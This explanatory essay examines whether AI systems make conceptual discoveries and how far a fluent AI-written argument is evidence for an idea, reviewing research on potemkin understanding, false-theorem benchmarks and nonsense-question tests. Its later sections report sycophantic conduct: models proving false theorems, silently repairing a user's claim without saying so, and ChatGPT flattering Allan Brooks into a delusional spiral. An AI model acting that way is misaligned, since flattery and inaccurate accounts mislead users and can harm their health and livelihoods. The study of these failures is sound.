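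Krenn and Champion acknowledge that such measures leave out a lot, including the sense of beauty that scientists often report when something surprises them. A program can measure how far an idea lies from known ones, or check whether anyone has linked two concepts before, but distance is weak evidence of importance. Usefulness is easier to estimate for recipes than for scientific concepts, which no database rates for pleasantness. In 2013 an IBM project called Chef Watson looked for recipes that combined high Bayesian surprise with high predicted pleasantness, and chefs rated many of the results as both new and pleasant.

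Krenn and Champion also argue that when a machine's design beats every human one, it must contain new ideas that people can learn from. Sometimes it does, though physicists have taken weeks to find them. Krenn and his colleagues could confirm the calculated performance of a set of AI-designed gravitational-wave detectors, but after half a year they still couldn't explain why the designs worked. The designs may contain an idea that nobody has seen yet. Or the designs may outperform human ones through many small adjustments that don't add up to an idea, in which case the machine has solved a problem without making a conceptual discovery.

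### Three cases

Suppose first that the system restates the user's sentence about newcomers more clearly and at greater length. That is not a discovery on any of these views. The rules of grammar Boden describes already allowed the new wording, the restatement closes no gap, and a competent and reflective economist who wrote the same paragraph would not have discovered anything either. At most, on the collective view, the system could have a small share in the discovery if the user's sentence was itself one and the clearer version helped others see it.

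Suppose next that the system derives a true consequence that nobody had seen, such as that a profession with a strict licensing board will have older beginners. Boden would call this exploration, and H-creative if it is surprising and valuable. A cognitivist would ask whether the system can explain why the consequence matters and when it would fail. On the collective view, the system, the user and Jones all have a claim to the discovery. Under Duede and Friedman's definition, the answer depends on what economists already wondered about or expected. If they had been puzzled by late starts in that profession, the derivation bridges a gap, and if they had expected the opposite, it reveals one. If nobody had wondered or expected anything, it does neither. Bayesian surprise handles this last case better because it can measure a smaller change in belief, such as from "no idea" to "probably older".

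The last case is the hardest. Suppose the essay remarks in passing that newcomers need to know some things to do the work, and other things only to avoid repeating past work. Suppose also that nobody has drawn this distinction before, and that the user skims past it. A year later, an economist reads the essay and realises that better search tools reduce the second burden but not the first, which explains why these tools have not shortened anyone's training.

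The system is then in roughly Priestley's position, and the economist, who already had a question, is in Lavoisier's. Kuhn would probably refuse to choose between them. A cognitivist would credit the economist, unless the system could have explained the point of the distinction when it wrote it. Duede and Friedman's treatment of the farmers suggests the same answer, though they would have to credit the system if it had singled out the distinction and followed it up, as Bell Burnell did with the scruff. On the collective view, the system gets a share of the credit for originality in either case. Bayesian surprise would have been low when the essay appeared, because nobody yet had a hypothesis that used the distinction.

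The user could have learned more at the time by asking the system which of the essay's distinctions was most worth building on, and why. If the essay contained forty distinctions and the system ranked this one no higher than the rest, then the economist made most of the discovery by picking it out.

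## Experiments on explaining a concept and applying it

A person who can explain why a distinction matters can usually apply it too. Experiments since 2023 suggest that explanation is a less reliable sign of this ability in language models, though the best-known experiments tested models that are now old.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a case in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then showed it a four-line poem whose first line ended in "out" and asked for the missing last word of the third line. It suggested "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it seemed to recognise that they don't rhyme. The researchers call a failure like this a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages,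 which were façades with nothing behind them.

### What passing an exam proves

A teacher can use a few questions to test whether a student understands haiku, even though there are endless poems to ask about. Mancoridis and colleagues think this works because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. For example, a student who believes a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

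To make this precise, they let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f: X → {0, 1}, which gives 1 to the strings it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have, including mistaken ones. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings for which this holds:

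if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

So the only human interpretation that gets everything in S right is the correct one. Suppose people make only three mistakes about haiku. The table shows the answer to "Is this a haiku?" under each interpretation, and the last row gives the answers of a hypothetical language model.

| Interpretation | Poem A (5-7-5) | Poem B (5-8-5) | Poem C (6-6-5) | Poem D (5-7-6, on cherry blossom) |
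|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | No | Yes | No | No |
| Any three short lines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any three lines with 17 syllables in all | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Invented model | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Poems A and C form a keystone set. A student who accepts A can't believe in 5-8-5, and one who rejects C can't hold either of the other two mistaken views. The model also gets A and C right, but it accepts D, perhaps because so many haiku are about cherry blossom. No person in this example makes that mistake, so the teacher had no reason to ask about D. The model has what Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding, since it gets the keystone set right but f ≠ f\*, and poem D is a potemkin.

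They conclude that an exam for people is a valid test of models if F_l, the set of interpretations that models might have, is the same as F_h. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the exam would also be valid if every mistaken interpretation in F_l led to a wrong answer on at least one question in S. But nobody can list all the ways a language model might misread a concept, so nobody can check either condition. A model with a high exam score will probably do well on more questions of the same kind, but the score doesn't guarantee that it can use the concept elsewhere.

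### Defining a concept and then using it

To find out how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used a correct definition as the keystone. They report 3,159 labelled items, though their figures for the separate tasks add up to a slightly different total.

The models first had to define each concept. The researchers graded all 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2 per cent correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways.

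In the classification task, a model had to decide whether an example was an instance of the concept. The researchers wrote some of the literary examples and took others from poetry competitions held after the models' training ended. Doctoral students in economics supplied the game theory examples. For the biases, psychologists read 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and judged whether the writers showed particular biases.

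In the generation task, the model had to produce an example of the concept that met certain constraints. It might have to write a passage about friendship that illustrated a literary technique, used dialogue and contained the word "gravity", or construct a game with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse.

The third task was editing. GPT-4o had correctly defined a haiku, but it gave a wrong answer when asked to complete one whose first line ended in "man". The other two lines, "It's better for you to wane" and "Let it float away", already had seven and five syllables, so it only needed to add four suitable syllables before "man".

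A model's potemkin rate is the share of these questions it answered incorrectly about concepts it had defined correctly. For classification, the researchers doubled that share, because someone who guesses between yes and no will be right half the time:

potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

A rate of 1 therefore means that the model did no better than guessing.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
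|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | About 27.5% | DeepSeek-R1, 0.47 | Qwen2-VL, 0.66 |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% | Claude 3.5, 0.23 | Qwen2-VL, 0.62 |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% | Claude 3.5, 0.29 | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL, 0.52 |

The 0.55 is twice the share of examples that the models misclassified, so they classified almost three quarters correctly. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, mistakenly halves the figures for generation and editing too, although the researchers had not doubled them. Two models had a rate of 1.00 for generating examples in game theory, with a standard error of zero, because every example they produced was wrong.

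Averaged over the seven models, the raw error rate for classification was about 21 per cent in game theory and 35 per cent for psychological biases. In generation the order was reversed, with about 71 per cent of answers wrong in game theory and only 16 per cent for biases. Writing a story about someone who falls for the sunk cost fallacy is probably easier than filling a matrix with numbers that satisfy several conditions at once. It is also harder to tell whether an anonymous Reddit user shows "naive cynicism" than whether a strategy is dominant. Three psychologists voted on each label, so some answers marked wrong may have matched the minority vote.

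Defining a concept correctly may be too easy a test of understanding. In a supplementary analysis, Mancoridis and colleagues also required models to classify up to four examples correctly. If a model passed, they counted it as understanding the concept only if it then answered ten further questions correctly. The share of passing models that did so rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four examples. They call the gain modest, but ten correct answers is a demanding standard. A model that was right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would meet it only about 60 per cent of the time.

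### Models that disagree with themselves

A model might have a consistent but slightly mistaken concept, like the student who believes a haiku's syllable pattern is 5-8-5, or it might apply the concept inconsistently. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce five true and five false instances of each concept. They then showed each instance to the same model in a separate query and asked whether it was an instance of the concept. For example, a model might offer "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme (an imperfect rhyme) and then deny that they are one.

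The average incoherence score was 0.22. This score is also doubled, so the models contradicted themselves in about 11 per cent of cases. Overall scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. In game theory, Claude 3.5 scored 1.04, slightly worse than chance. Contradictory answers don't reveal what happens inside a model, but they do rule out a single misconception applied consistently.

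The second procedure is automatic and doesn't need experts. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. If it answers correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them, and then grades each answer. The researchers also have the model insert a subtle error into its answers and grade those versions, because a model that approved everything would otherwise look consistent. In one example, Claude correctly identified second cousins and then wrote its own question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, but then marked that answer wrong.

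The average rate was 0.62, which means that about 31 per cent of the grades differed from what the researchers expected. They call this a lower bound because the procedure can't detect when a model approves its own wrong answer. But some of the disagreements may have nothing to do with the concept. The grading prompt told the model to accept an answer only if it was completely correct, including the reasoning, so an arithmetic mistake would be enough to fail one. The subtle error may also not have been an error. The figure is a lower bound on conceptual misunderstanding only if such cases are rare.

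The two measures also rank the models very differently. Gemini 2.0 scored 0.09 for incoherence, which is close to perfect, but 0.86 on the automatic procedure, while GPT-4o scored 0.64 for incoherence and 0.46 on the automatic procedure. The two measures probably don't capture the same underlying defect.

### Whether the test was fair

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their tasks to people. They argue from selected examples that people who understood the concept would not make these mistakes. Some examples are convincing. GPT-4o stated the triangle inequality correctly and then could not name a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, when any number between 5 and 9 would have worked. But we can't tell from a few striking mistakes how often people would fail the other questions. This omission is common in the field. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language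 model benchmarks, counted 305 papers without a human comparison and 146 with one.

The omission matters more here than in most studies, because the definition of a potemkin depends on what people do. The LessWrong post objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Someone can learn that an anapest is two unstressed syllables followed by a stressed one and still fail to find any in a poem. If this is common, a definition isn't a keystone for people, and a model that defines an anapest but misses one has made a mistake that people also make. Even so, the post's guess is that people would make fewer mistakes than the models did, which seems likely for haiku but less likely for accismus, the feigned refusal of something one wants.

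Mancoridis and colleagues could reply that a poet who miscounts a line still understands haiku. That is surely true, but f = f\* requires the right answer on every string, so the poet can meet that standard only if the slip doesn't count as part of the poet's interpretation. A model's slips would then deserve the same allowance, and the experiment doesn't separate slips from misunderstandings. Keller and Eisenmann make a related point about critics who infer from a model's failure on particular tasks that it lacks a capacity altogether. That inference is valid only if a system must have a capacity at a human level or not at all.

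Language models have particular trouble with syllables because they work with tokens, which need not match syllables. A model that miscounts might still know what a haiku is, just as a person with poor hearing can know what a rhyme is. The same model may fail a haiku test alone but pass with a program that counts syllables, so a claim about understanding could refer to the model or to the model and program together. *Machine understanding* (2026) proposes that anyone who makes such a claim should specify both the system and what it is supposed to understand.

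Other features of the design may have raised the rates. The generation task combined the concept with unrelated constraints, so a good paradox could fail for containing adjectives, which the prompt had banned. In that task, each model also wrote only one answer per concept, and a different prompt might have produced a better one. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists problems that tests designed for people don't address, including sensitivity to prompts, answers that aren't independent of one another, and changes over time.

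Even if constraints and bad luck caused half of the errors in generation and editing, the models would still have failed a fifth of those tasks for concepts they could define. The study supports the claim that a correct definition was a poor guide to correct use in these models, which is narrower than the claim its title suggests.

### An earlier gap between writing and judging

West and colleagues had found a similar gap two years earlier. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), they proposed that a model can be better at producing expert-looking work than at understanding it, whereas people usually have to understand such work before they can produce it. Let g be how well someone or something generates answers to a task t, and u how well it understands them. Their hypothesis is that

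g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

where ε is a reasonably large number. In words, a person who writes as well as the model will understand considerably more.

"The Generative AI Paradox" measured understanding in two ways. In the selective test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to pick the right answer from a list, and in the interrogative test they had to answer questions about text they had just written. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at generating answers but did worse at selecting them. Selection accuracy depended heavily on how obvious the wrong options were. When GPT-4 had to choose the best summary of a news article, it was right every time if the other summaries were clearly off topic, but only 19 per cent of the time if they were wrong in subtle ways. People remained accurate in both cases.

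In the interrogative test, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years sketching designs for a house, and then said that they had sketched only one design. West and colleagues also asked people which answers they preferred, and participants often chose GPT-4's, typically because they were longer, more elegant and more informative. The same qualities make an elaboration impressive, but in this experiment they did not indicate that the model could answer questions about its own text.

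Unlike the potemkin study, this one included people, but it did not test the same people on both writing and judging. The human answers came from existing datasets, and paid workers did the selection tasks. For the interrogative test, West and colleagues assumed that people can answer simple questions about their own writing. That is plausible, though people may forget what they meant in something they wrote long ago.

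Both models in the study are long out of date, so the result is useful mainly as a historical example of how much a model's ability to write can differ from its ability to judge. The gap may be much smaller in current systems.

### Whether the gap remains in later models

The models in the potemkin study date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the study with models from 2026, so its rates should be taken to describe only those older models. Related experiments have had mixed results.

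The most encouraging result comes from physics. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested models on quantum field theory questions and sorted their wrong answers by type. Weaker models mostly applied the wrong physics. When the strongest models were wrong, they had usually applied the right physics but made another error, such as miscalculating or giving a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question called for. Misusing a familiar result is worth watching for in an essay on a well-known subject, because it is the error we would expect from a system that has stored a conclusion but not its conditions.

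The gap can still be very large when a model isn't told which concept a task requires. For example, if a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour, a model may correctly answer that she doesn't know the milk is sour and still predict that she will put it back. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models state what people know with how well they use it to predict or judge what people do. On the SimpleToM benchmark, the gap ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points. A Llama model was right 99.4 per cent of the time about what people knew, but only 27.5 per cent of the time when it had to apply that knowledge. On a second benchmark the gap was under nine points, and on part of a third a Qwen model did better on the applied questions. The size and direction of the gap therefore depend on the model and the task.

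Van Duijn and colleagues consider three explanations for such gaps. The model may lack the capacity, it may have the capacity but not use it unprompted, or it may represent the relevant facts without those facts affecting its behavior. They find some support for the second explanation, because models do better when a prompt leads them through the steps. If that is right, a user can get the correct prediction by asking "what does she know about the milk?" But the user has then noticed which concept applies, so the answer is weaker evidence that the model understands the concept independently.

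Models are also less reliable than they appear at recognising a correct definition, which the potemkin study treated as the easy part. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers altered technical definitions to make them wrong, and every model missed 69 of the alterations. One alteration removed the words "in a primary element" from the definition of a backup component that takes over after a failure. The definition still sounded complete but no longer specified which failure. Models that reason at length before answering sometimes did worse, apparently because they knew enough to fill in the missing part. In other cases, a model noticed the problem while reasoning but still accepted the definition. Models may also define terms that don't exist. In *PhantomBench* (2026), they did so more often when asked what a made-up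 term meant than when asked whether it existed.

Models can also be better at applying rules than at using them to explain a result. In *TempoBench* (2025), every frontier model could simulate a system's behaviour step by step with at least 75 per cent accuracy, and the best reached 96 per cent. They were much worse at identifying which inputs had caused an outcome. On one task, models without extended reasoning found about 94 per cent of the real causes, but they listed so many inputs that only about 48 per cent of those listed were real causes. An examiner who tested only application would have overrated these models.

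### Tests from research on children and animals

Infants and animals can't define their concepts, so psychologists had to develop other ways to test for them long before language models existed. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, suggests that these tests, along with those for patients with brain injuries, can be used to test AI. According to the abstract, current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. It presents no data, but the experiments on definitions and their use offer some support for this claim.

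Comparative psychologists also look at patterns because two animals can get the same total score on a memory test for entirely different reasons, which their errors may reveal. Lucy Cheke, a Cambridge psychologist who has tested animals, children and AI agents, emphasizes the "pattern, rather than sum, of performance", according to her OECD speaker biography. The average potemkin rate is a sum in this sense. It would be more informative to know whether a model that fails on haiku also fails on every other concept that involves counting, and succeeds on the rest.

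According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts*, developmental psychologists studying children discovered that people sort things by what they know about causes as well as by how similar they look. People know that someone with flu has a virus and a runny nose, and that the virus causes the runny nose. An examiner can test whether an AI system uses this causal knowledge by describing one patient with a runny nose from hay fever and another who carries the flu virus but feels fine. A system that goes by resemblance will diagnose flu in the first patient instead of the second.

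West and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Stojnić and others in which infants could reason about the causes of an agent's actions, while machine models could not. Those models are also old, but the method has an advantage over exams because it doesn't depend on anything the subject has read.

Another method is the property-generation task, in which people list the properties that a word such as "justice" brings to mind and researchers sort these into types. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) gave such tasks to language models and found that they relied on verbal associations far more than people did, with no sign that larger models came closer to the human pattern. This is evidence that models organise abstract concepts differently from people, but it doesn't establish that they lack those concepts. A person born blind would probably also list unusual properties for "red", but we wouldn't conclude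 from this that they misunderstand every sentence about traffic lights.

### Testing the system behind one essay

A user with the 2,000-word essay on newcomers in science has, in effect, a very long definition. How much should it raise the user's confidence that the system can apply the idea? Suppose the user starts at 50 per cent. Suppose also that systems able to apply a concept explain it correctly 97 per cent of the time, and systems unable to apply it do so 91 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, but they average 94 per cent, close to the rate in the potemkin study. After a correct explanation, the user's confidence should be

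0.97 / (0.97 + 0.91) ≈ 0.52

The explanation has hardly changed the user's confidence that the system is reliable, because nearly every system can give one. Five correct answers to new yes-or-no questions would raise that confidence from 50 to about 79 per cent. This assumes that a reliable system gets each question right 95 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 72.5 per cent, the average for classification in the study. It also assumes that the questions are independent and that none of the answers is in the training data.

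The user could adapt the three tasks from the potemkin study to the essay, and these tasks also cover several of the abilities on Hills's list. For classification, the user could describe an observatory whose teams have doubled because its new telescope needs more operators, and ask whether this is a case of the burden of knowledge. It isn't, although the essay will have mentioned larger teams as one of the burden's effects. For editing, the user could ask the system to change one fact so that the burden of knowledge does explain the larger teams. A good answer might be that the telescope runs itself, but interpreting its data now takes more training than one person can complete.

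To test generation, the user could ask the system to invent a field in which knowledge grows every year but newcomers need no more training than before. The user would then paste the description into a new conversation, without saying where it came from, and ask whether newcomers to the field face a growing burden. If the system answers yes, it has contradicted itself, and the user has a reason to distrust the essay's explanation, even if it reads well.

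## Whether a fluent elaboration shows that the idea is sound

A system could pass all these checks on the burden of knowledge and still write an equally good essay defending a false idea. A favourable essay is evidence for an idea only to the extent that the system would have done worse with a bad one. Many users care more about their idea than about the system, and they can easily mistake a long, well-argued reply for a sign that the idea is right.

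### What a favourable essay is worth

Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let S mean that the idea is sound and E that the system writes fluent support for it. In terms of odds, the rule is:

P(S | E) / P(not S | E) = [P(S) / P(not S)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | not S)]

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that 5 per cent of ideas like the user's are sound, which is odds of 1 to 19, and that the system writes fluent support for 99 per cent of sound ideas and 95 per cent of unsound ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04, and the essay raises the probability that the idea is sound from 5 per cent to about 5.2 per cent. If the system supported only 10 per cent of unsound ideas, the ratio would be 9.9, and an identical essay would raise the probability to about 34 per cent.

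This calculation assumes that the reader learns only that the system made a fluent case. A reader who checks the case, for example by looking up the patent data an essay mentions, learns more. But a system asked to support an idea may pick evidence that favors the idea, so the reader also has to find out what the system left out.

### False theorems

To estimate P(E | not S), researchers need ideas that they know to be false, and mathematics has many of them. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) took more than 600 problems from that year's competitions and used a language model to turn them into plausible but false theorems. One problem was to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a certain hexagon, and the altered version was to prove that the difference is 40, which is wrong. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist reviewed the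 results and kept 504.

Ten models then tried to prove these theorems, with as much time to reason as their settings allowed. GPT-5 did best, but it offered proofs of 29.0 per cent of the false theorems. DeepSeek-V3.1 offered proofs of 70.2 per cent. A language model sorted the replies, and its labels had matched human labels 95 per cent of the time on a sample of 250.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a harder version that newer models have faced. Researchers take statements from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers and change them so that they are false if the papers are right. A model passes if it says that the statement is false or that it can't prove it.

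The table converts some of the results into likelihood ratios. Neither benchmark measures how often a model claims to prove true statements, but that rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the share of false statements that the model claims to prove. The last column applies this maximum to a statement that had a 5 per cent chance of being true.

| Model | Test | False statements it claimed to prove | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Chance of truth after a claimed proof, at most |
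|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | BrokenMath | 29% | 3.4 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | BrokenMath | 70% | 1.4 | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | BrokenArXiv | 28% | 3.5 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | BrokenArXiv | 62% | 1.6 | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | BrokenArXiv | 84% | 1.2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | BrokenArXiv | 96% | 1.05 | 5% |

The invented figure of 95 per cent was therefore plausible in the spring of 2026. GPT-5.5 came out about a month after GPT-5.4 and produced less than half as many false claims, so these rates can change quickly. Even so, a claimed proof from one of these models should hardly change someone's mind about an unlikely theorem if they can't check the proof.

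### Nonsense questions

Most seed ideas are not theorems. The 100 questions in Peter Gostev's BullshitBench are closer to typical seed ideas. They come from software, finance, law, medicine and physics, and they use real terms but make no sense, so a good answer rejects them. AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"* gives the example of a question about how much of the variation in a company's quarterly profit comes from the font weight of its invoices and how much from the colours of its financial dashboards.

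The model-comparison platform Arena reports results for 88 combinations of model and settings, ranging from GPT-4o-mini, which clearly rejected 2 per cent of the questions, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which clearly rejected 91 per cent. Claude models took the first 11 places, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each reached 48 per cent. In May 2026 Gostev added the chat version of GPT-5.5, which clearly rejected 34 of the questions and partly challenged another 39, according to the project's page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that until the second half of 2025, models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time.

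More reasoning did not reliably help, and in several model families it made the results worse. Arena suggests that training on problems teaches models to solve whatever they are given, so they use extra reasoning to build an answer instead of questioning the problem. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) cites broader evidence that models often follow the most noticeable features of a prompt and fail to consider whether the task makes sense.

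Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models that graded the answers, and the graders agreed only about 80 per cent of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The gap between 2 and 91 per cent is too large for either problem to explain. The two benchmarks also rank developers differently, since GPT-5.5 was best at rejecting false theorems and Claude Opus 4.6 was the worst of the models in the table. A system may detect that invoice fonts are unrelated to profits and still miss a reversed implication in a theorem. The user's sentence about newcomers is more like the theorem, because it makes sense and could be subtly wrong.

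### Why a test needs true statements too

A system that rejected everything would get full marks on all three benchmarks, but its rejections would be uninformative. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) avoided this problem by testing a small model on both 200 true statements from mathematics papers and 200 altered, false versions. Before they trained it for the task, the model called 38.5 per cent of the true statements false, and 38.0 per cent of the false ones. The likelihood ratio of its "false" verdict was therefore 0.99, which means the verdict was almost no evidence of whether a statement was false.

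Training raised this ratio to 1.53. The trained model called 79 per cent of the false statements false, but also 51.5 per cent of the true ones. A user with a favourite idea cares more about a verdict of "true". The trained model accepted about 48 per cent of true statements and 21 per cent of false ones, a ratio of about 2.3, so its approval would raise a 5 per cent chance that an idea is true to about 11 per cent.

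Cheng and colleagues also show that a test containing only false statements can be misleading. Training raised the model's score on one version of BrokenArXiv from 40 to 87 per cent, but they warn readers not to take this at face value, because a model can gain on that test simply by answering "false" more often. The same warning applies to the scores in the table above, including GPT-5.5's. However, *Beyond Benchmarks* shows that GPT-5.5 can solve 74 per cent of a set of research-level problems, so it doesn't reject everything.

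### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. One cause is the stage of training in which people rank answers. Petrov and colleagues cite Sharma and others, who found that human raters and the models trained to imitate them sometimes prefer a persuasive answer to a true one. They also cite a finding that models agree most readily with users who express strong opinions.

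A model may also offer a false proof because it fails to notice the error, rather than because it tends to agree with the user. Petrov and colleagues found that models that solved more of the original problems tended to offer fewer proofs of false theorems (a correlation of −0.62), although DeepSeek-V3.1 was among the best at solving problems and the worst at rejecting false theorems.

Models also accept their own claims too readily. In another experiment, Petrov and colleagues asked models to invent a theorem, secretly replaced each answer with one of the study's false theorems, and then asked the models to prove it. The models produced false proofs more often than before, by up to 15.6 percentage points. This is a problem in long conversations about an idea, because after a few exchanges much of what the system elaborates is its own earlier text.

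### Changes that help

The easiest change is to ask the system to check that a claim is true before arguing for it. With this instruction, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs in BrokenMath fell by 34 percentage points, to about 36 per cent. The improvement came mostly from replies in which a model repaired the theorem and proved the new version without mentioning the mistake. This only partly helps the user, because someone who believes that deeper fields have older beginners might receive a sound essay about narrower specialists instead and conclude that their own claim was right.

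Asking for a refutation gives the system permission to disagree, but the refutation counts against the idea only if the system would have found a sound idea harder to refute. The same rule applies to an essay in favour. Comparing the idea with a rival is more informative. When the model trained by Cheng and colleagues judged a true statement and its altered version, it gave them different verdicts in 41 per cent of pairs, and it was right in 84 per cent of those. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 5.3, which would raise a 5 per cent chance to about 22 per cent.

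A user can make a rough version of this comparison without any training data. The original prompt was "science slows down because each newcomer has more to learn first". In a new conversation, the user could ask for an equally full argument that science slows down because each newcomer has *less* to learn first. The system might write that short training produces narrow researchers who miss connections, and cite the decline of broad education. If the second essay is as convincing as the first, neither is much evidence that its idea is sound.

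It should also help if the user hides whose idea it is by presenting it as a stranger's, in neutral words, in a conversation with no history. This follows from the findings about strong opinions and about a model's own theorems, though neither experiment tested a stranger's idea directly.

Having models check their own or each other's work has had moderate success. Petrov and colleagues let a small model revise its own proofs repeatedly, which cut its false proofs from 55.6 to 43.1 per cent. Choosing the best of four answers helped less, because the model choosing among them often picked a false proof over an honest refusal. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026) describes a more elaborate system, in which a model that gets stuck can consult a "council" of models from other companies. It solved six or seven of ten hard problems, the best result in that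 test, but at considerable cost.

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that more suspicion makes a model worse at answering ordinary questions if the model is bad at checking the assumptions behind questions.

A formal proof is by far the strongest check where one is possible. The system writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program verifies every step. A false statement has no such proof, so the main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from what the user meant. Suppose such a mismatch lets one false idea in a thousand pass. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 could formally prove about 17 per cent of 41 research-level statements. A verified proof would then be about 170 times as likely for a true idea as for a false one, enough to raise the chance that the idea is true from 5 per cent to 90 per cent. Failure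 to find a proof would be very weak evidence against the idea, since the model fails on most true statements too.

Few seed ideas can be fully checked by a program. A program could verify that equal starting ages follow from Jones's assumptions, but not that people choose their fields as he assumes.

### What a long essay does to its reader

Readers can also be a source of error, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of these devices work, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. In *Knowing the limits of one’s understanding* (2004),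 Mills and Keil note that adults judge their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately, so the illusion is more than general overconfidence. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that scientists may be subject to it as well.

In these experiments, people discovered how little they understood when they had to explain it. A user who receives a finished essay never has to do this. They can follow each sentence about depth and breadth, feel that it all makes sense, and still be unable to say why deeper fields don't have older beginners. They may not notice until someone asks, but they can find out sooner by closing the essay and writing the explanation from memory.

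Mark Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), showed people a model's answers to questions along with its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People generally overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. Their judgments improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's actual confidence. The questions were factual and had known answers, and there is no obvious reason to expect readers to do better with a new idea, when nobody knows yet whether it is right.

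References can also make an essay look better supported than it is. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) cites a study of AI tools for legal research. These tools gave false information, or claimed that a real source supported something it did not, between 17 and 33 per cent of the time.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024), Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett extended the argument to science and warned of three illusions. Scientists who rely on AI may believe they understand a subject more deeply than they do. They may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools. They may also assume that a tool has no point of view, although it inherits one from its data and its makers. Messeri and Crockett drew on earlier research about people and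 did not test scientists who use AI, so their claims are better read as predictions.

A later experiment supports part of the first one. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues, in *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2026), let people use ChatGPT on logic questions from an American law school admission test. The participants did better than people normally do but overestimated their scores by about four points out of twenty. This shows that users misjudge how well they have done with AI, which is not quite the same as misjudging how well they understand a theory.

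### A false breakthrough

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from the Toronto area, had used ChatGPT for years for everyday questions. In May 2025, NPR (2026) reports, he asked it about pi. The conversation moved on to the nature of mathematics, and ChatGPT told him that he was creating a new framework, which he and the chatbot called "chronoarithmics". According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, the framework was based on the idea that numbers are not static, and ChatGPT told him that it could have valuable practical uses.

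Hill and Freedman (2025) reported the story in the *New York Times* that August, in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens*. Brooks spent nearly 300 hours on the conversation in about three weeks. He came to believe that the theory could break encryption and make levitation possible, and he contacted cybersecurity agencies. His work, health and family life suffered. But he asked for honest feedback more than 50 times, according to Futurism, and when he once asked whether he sounded delusional, ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy."

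Together, the fifty reassurances were hardly stronger evidence than the first alone, because they came from one system in one conversation and each reply was based on the ones before it. Fifty independent reassurances, each with the invented ratio of 1.04, would raise a 5 per cent chance to about 29 per cent.

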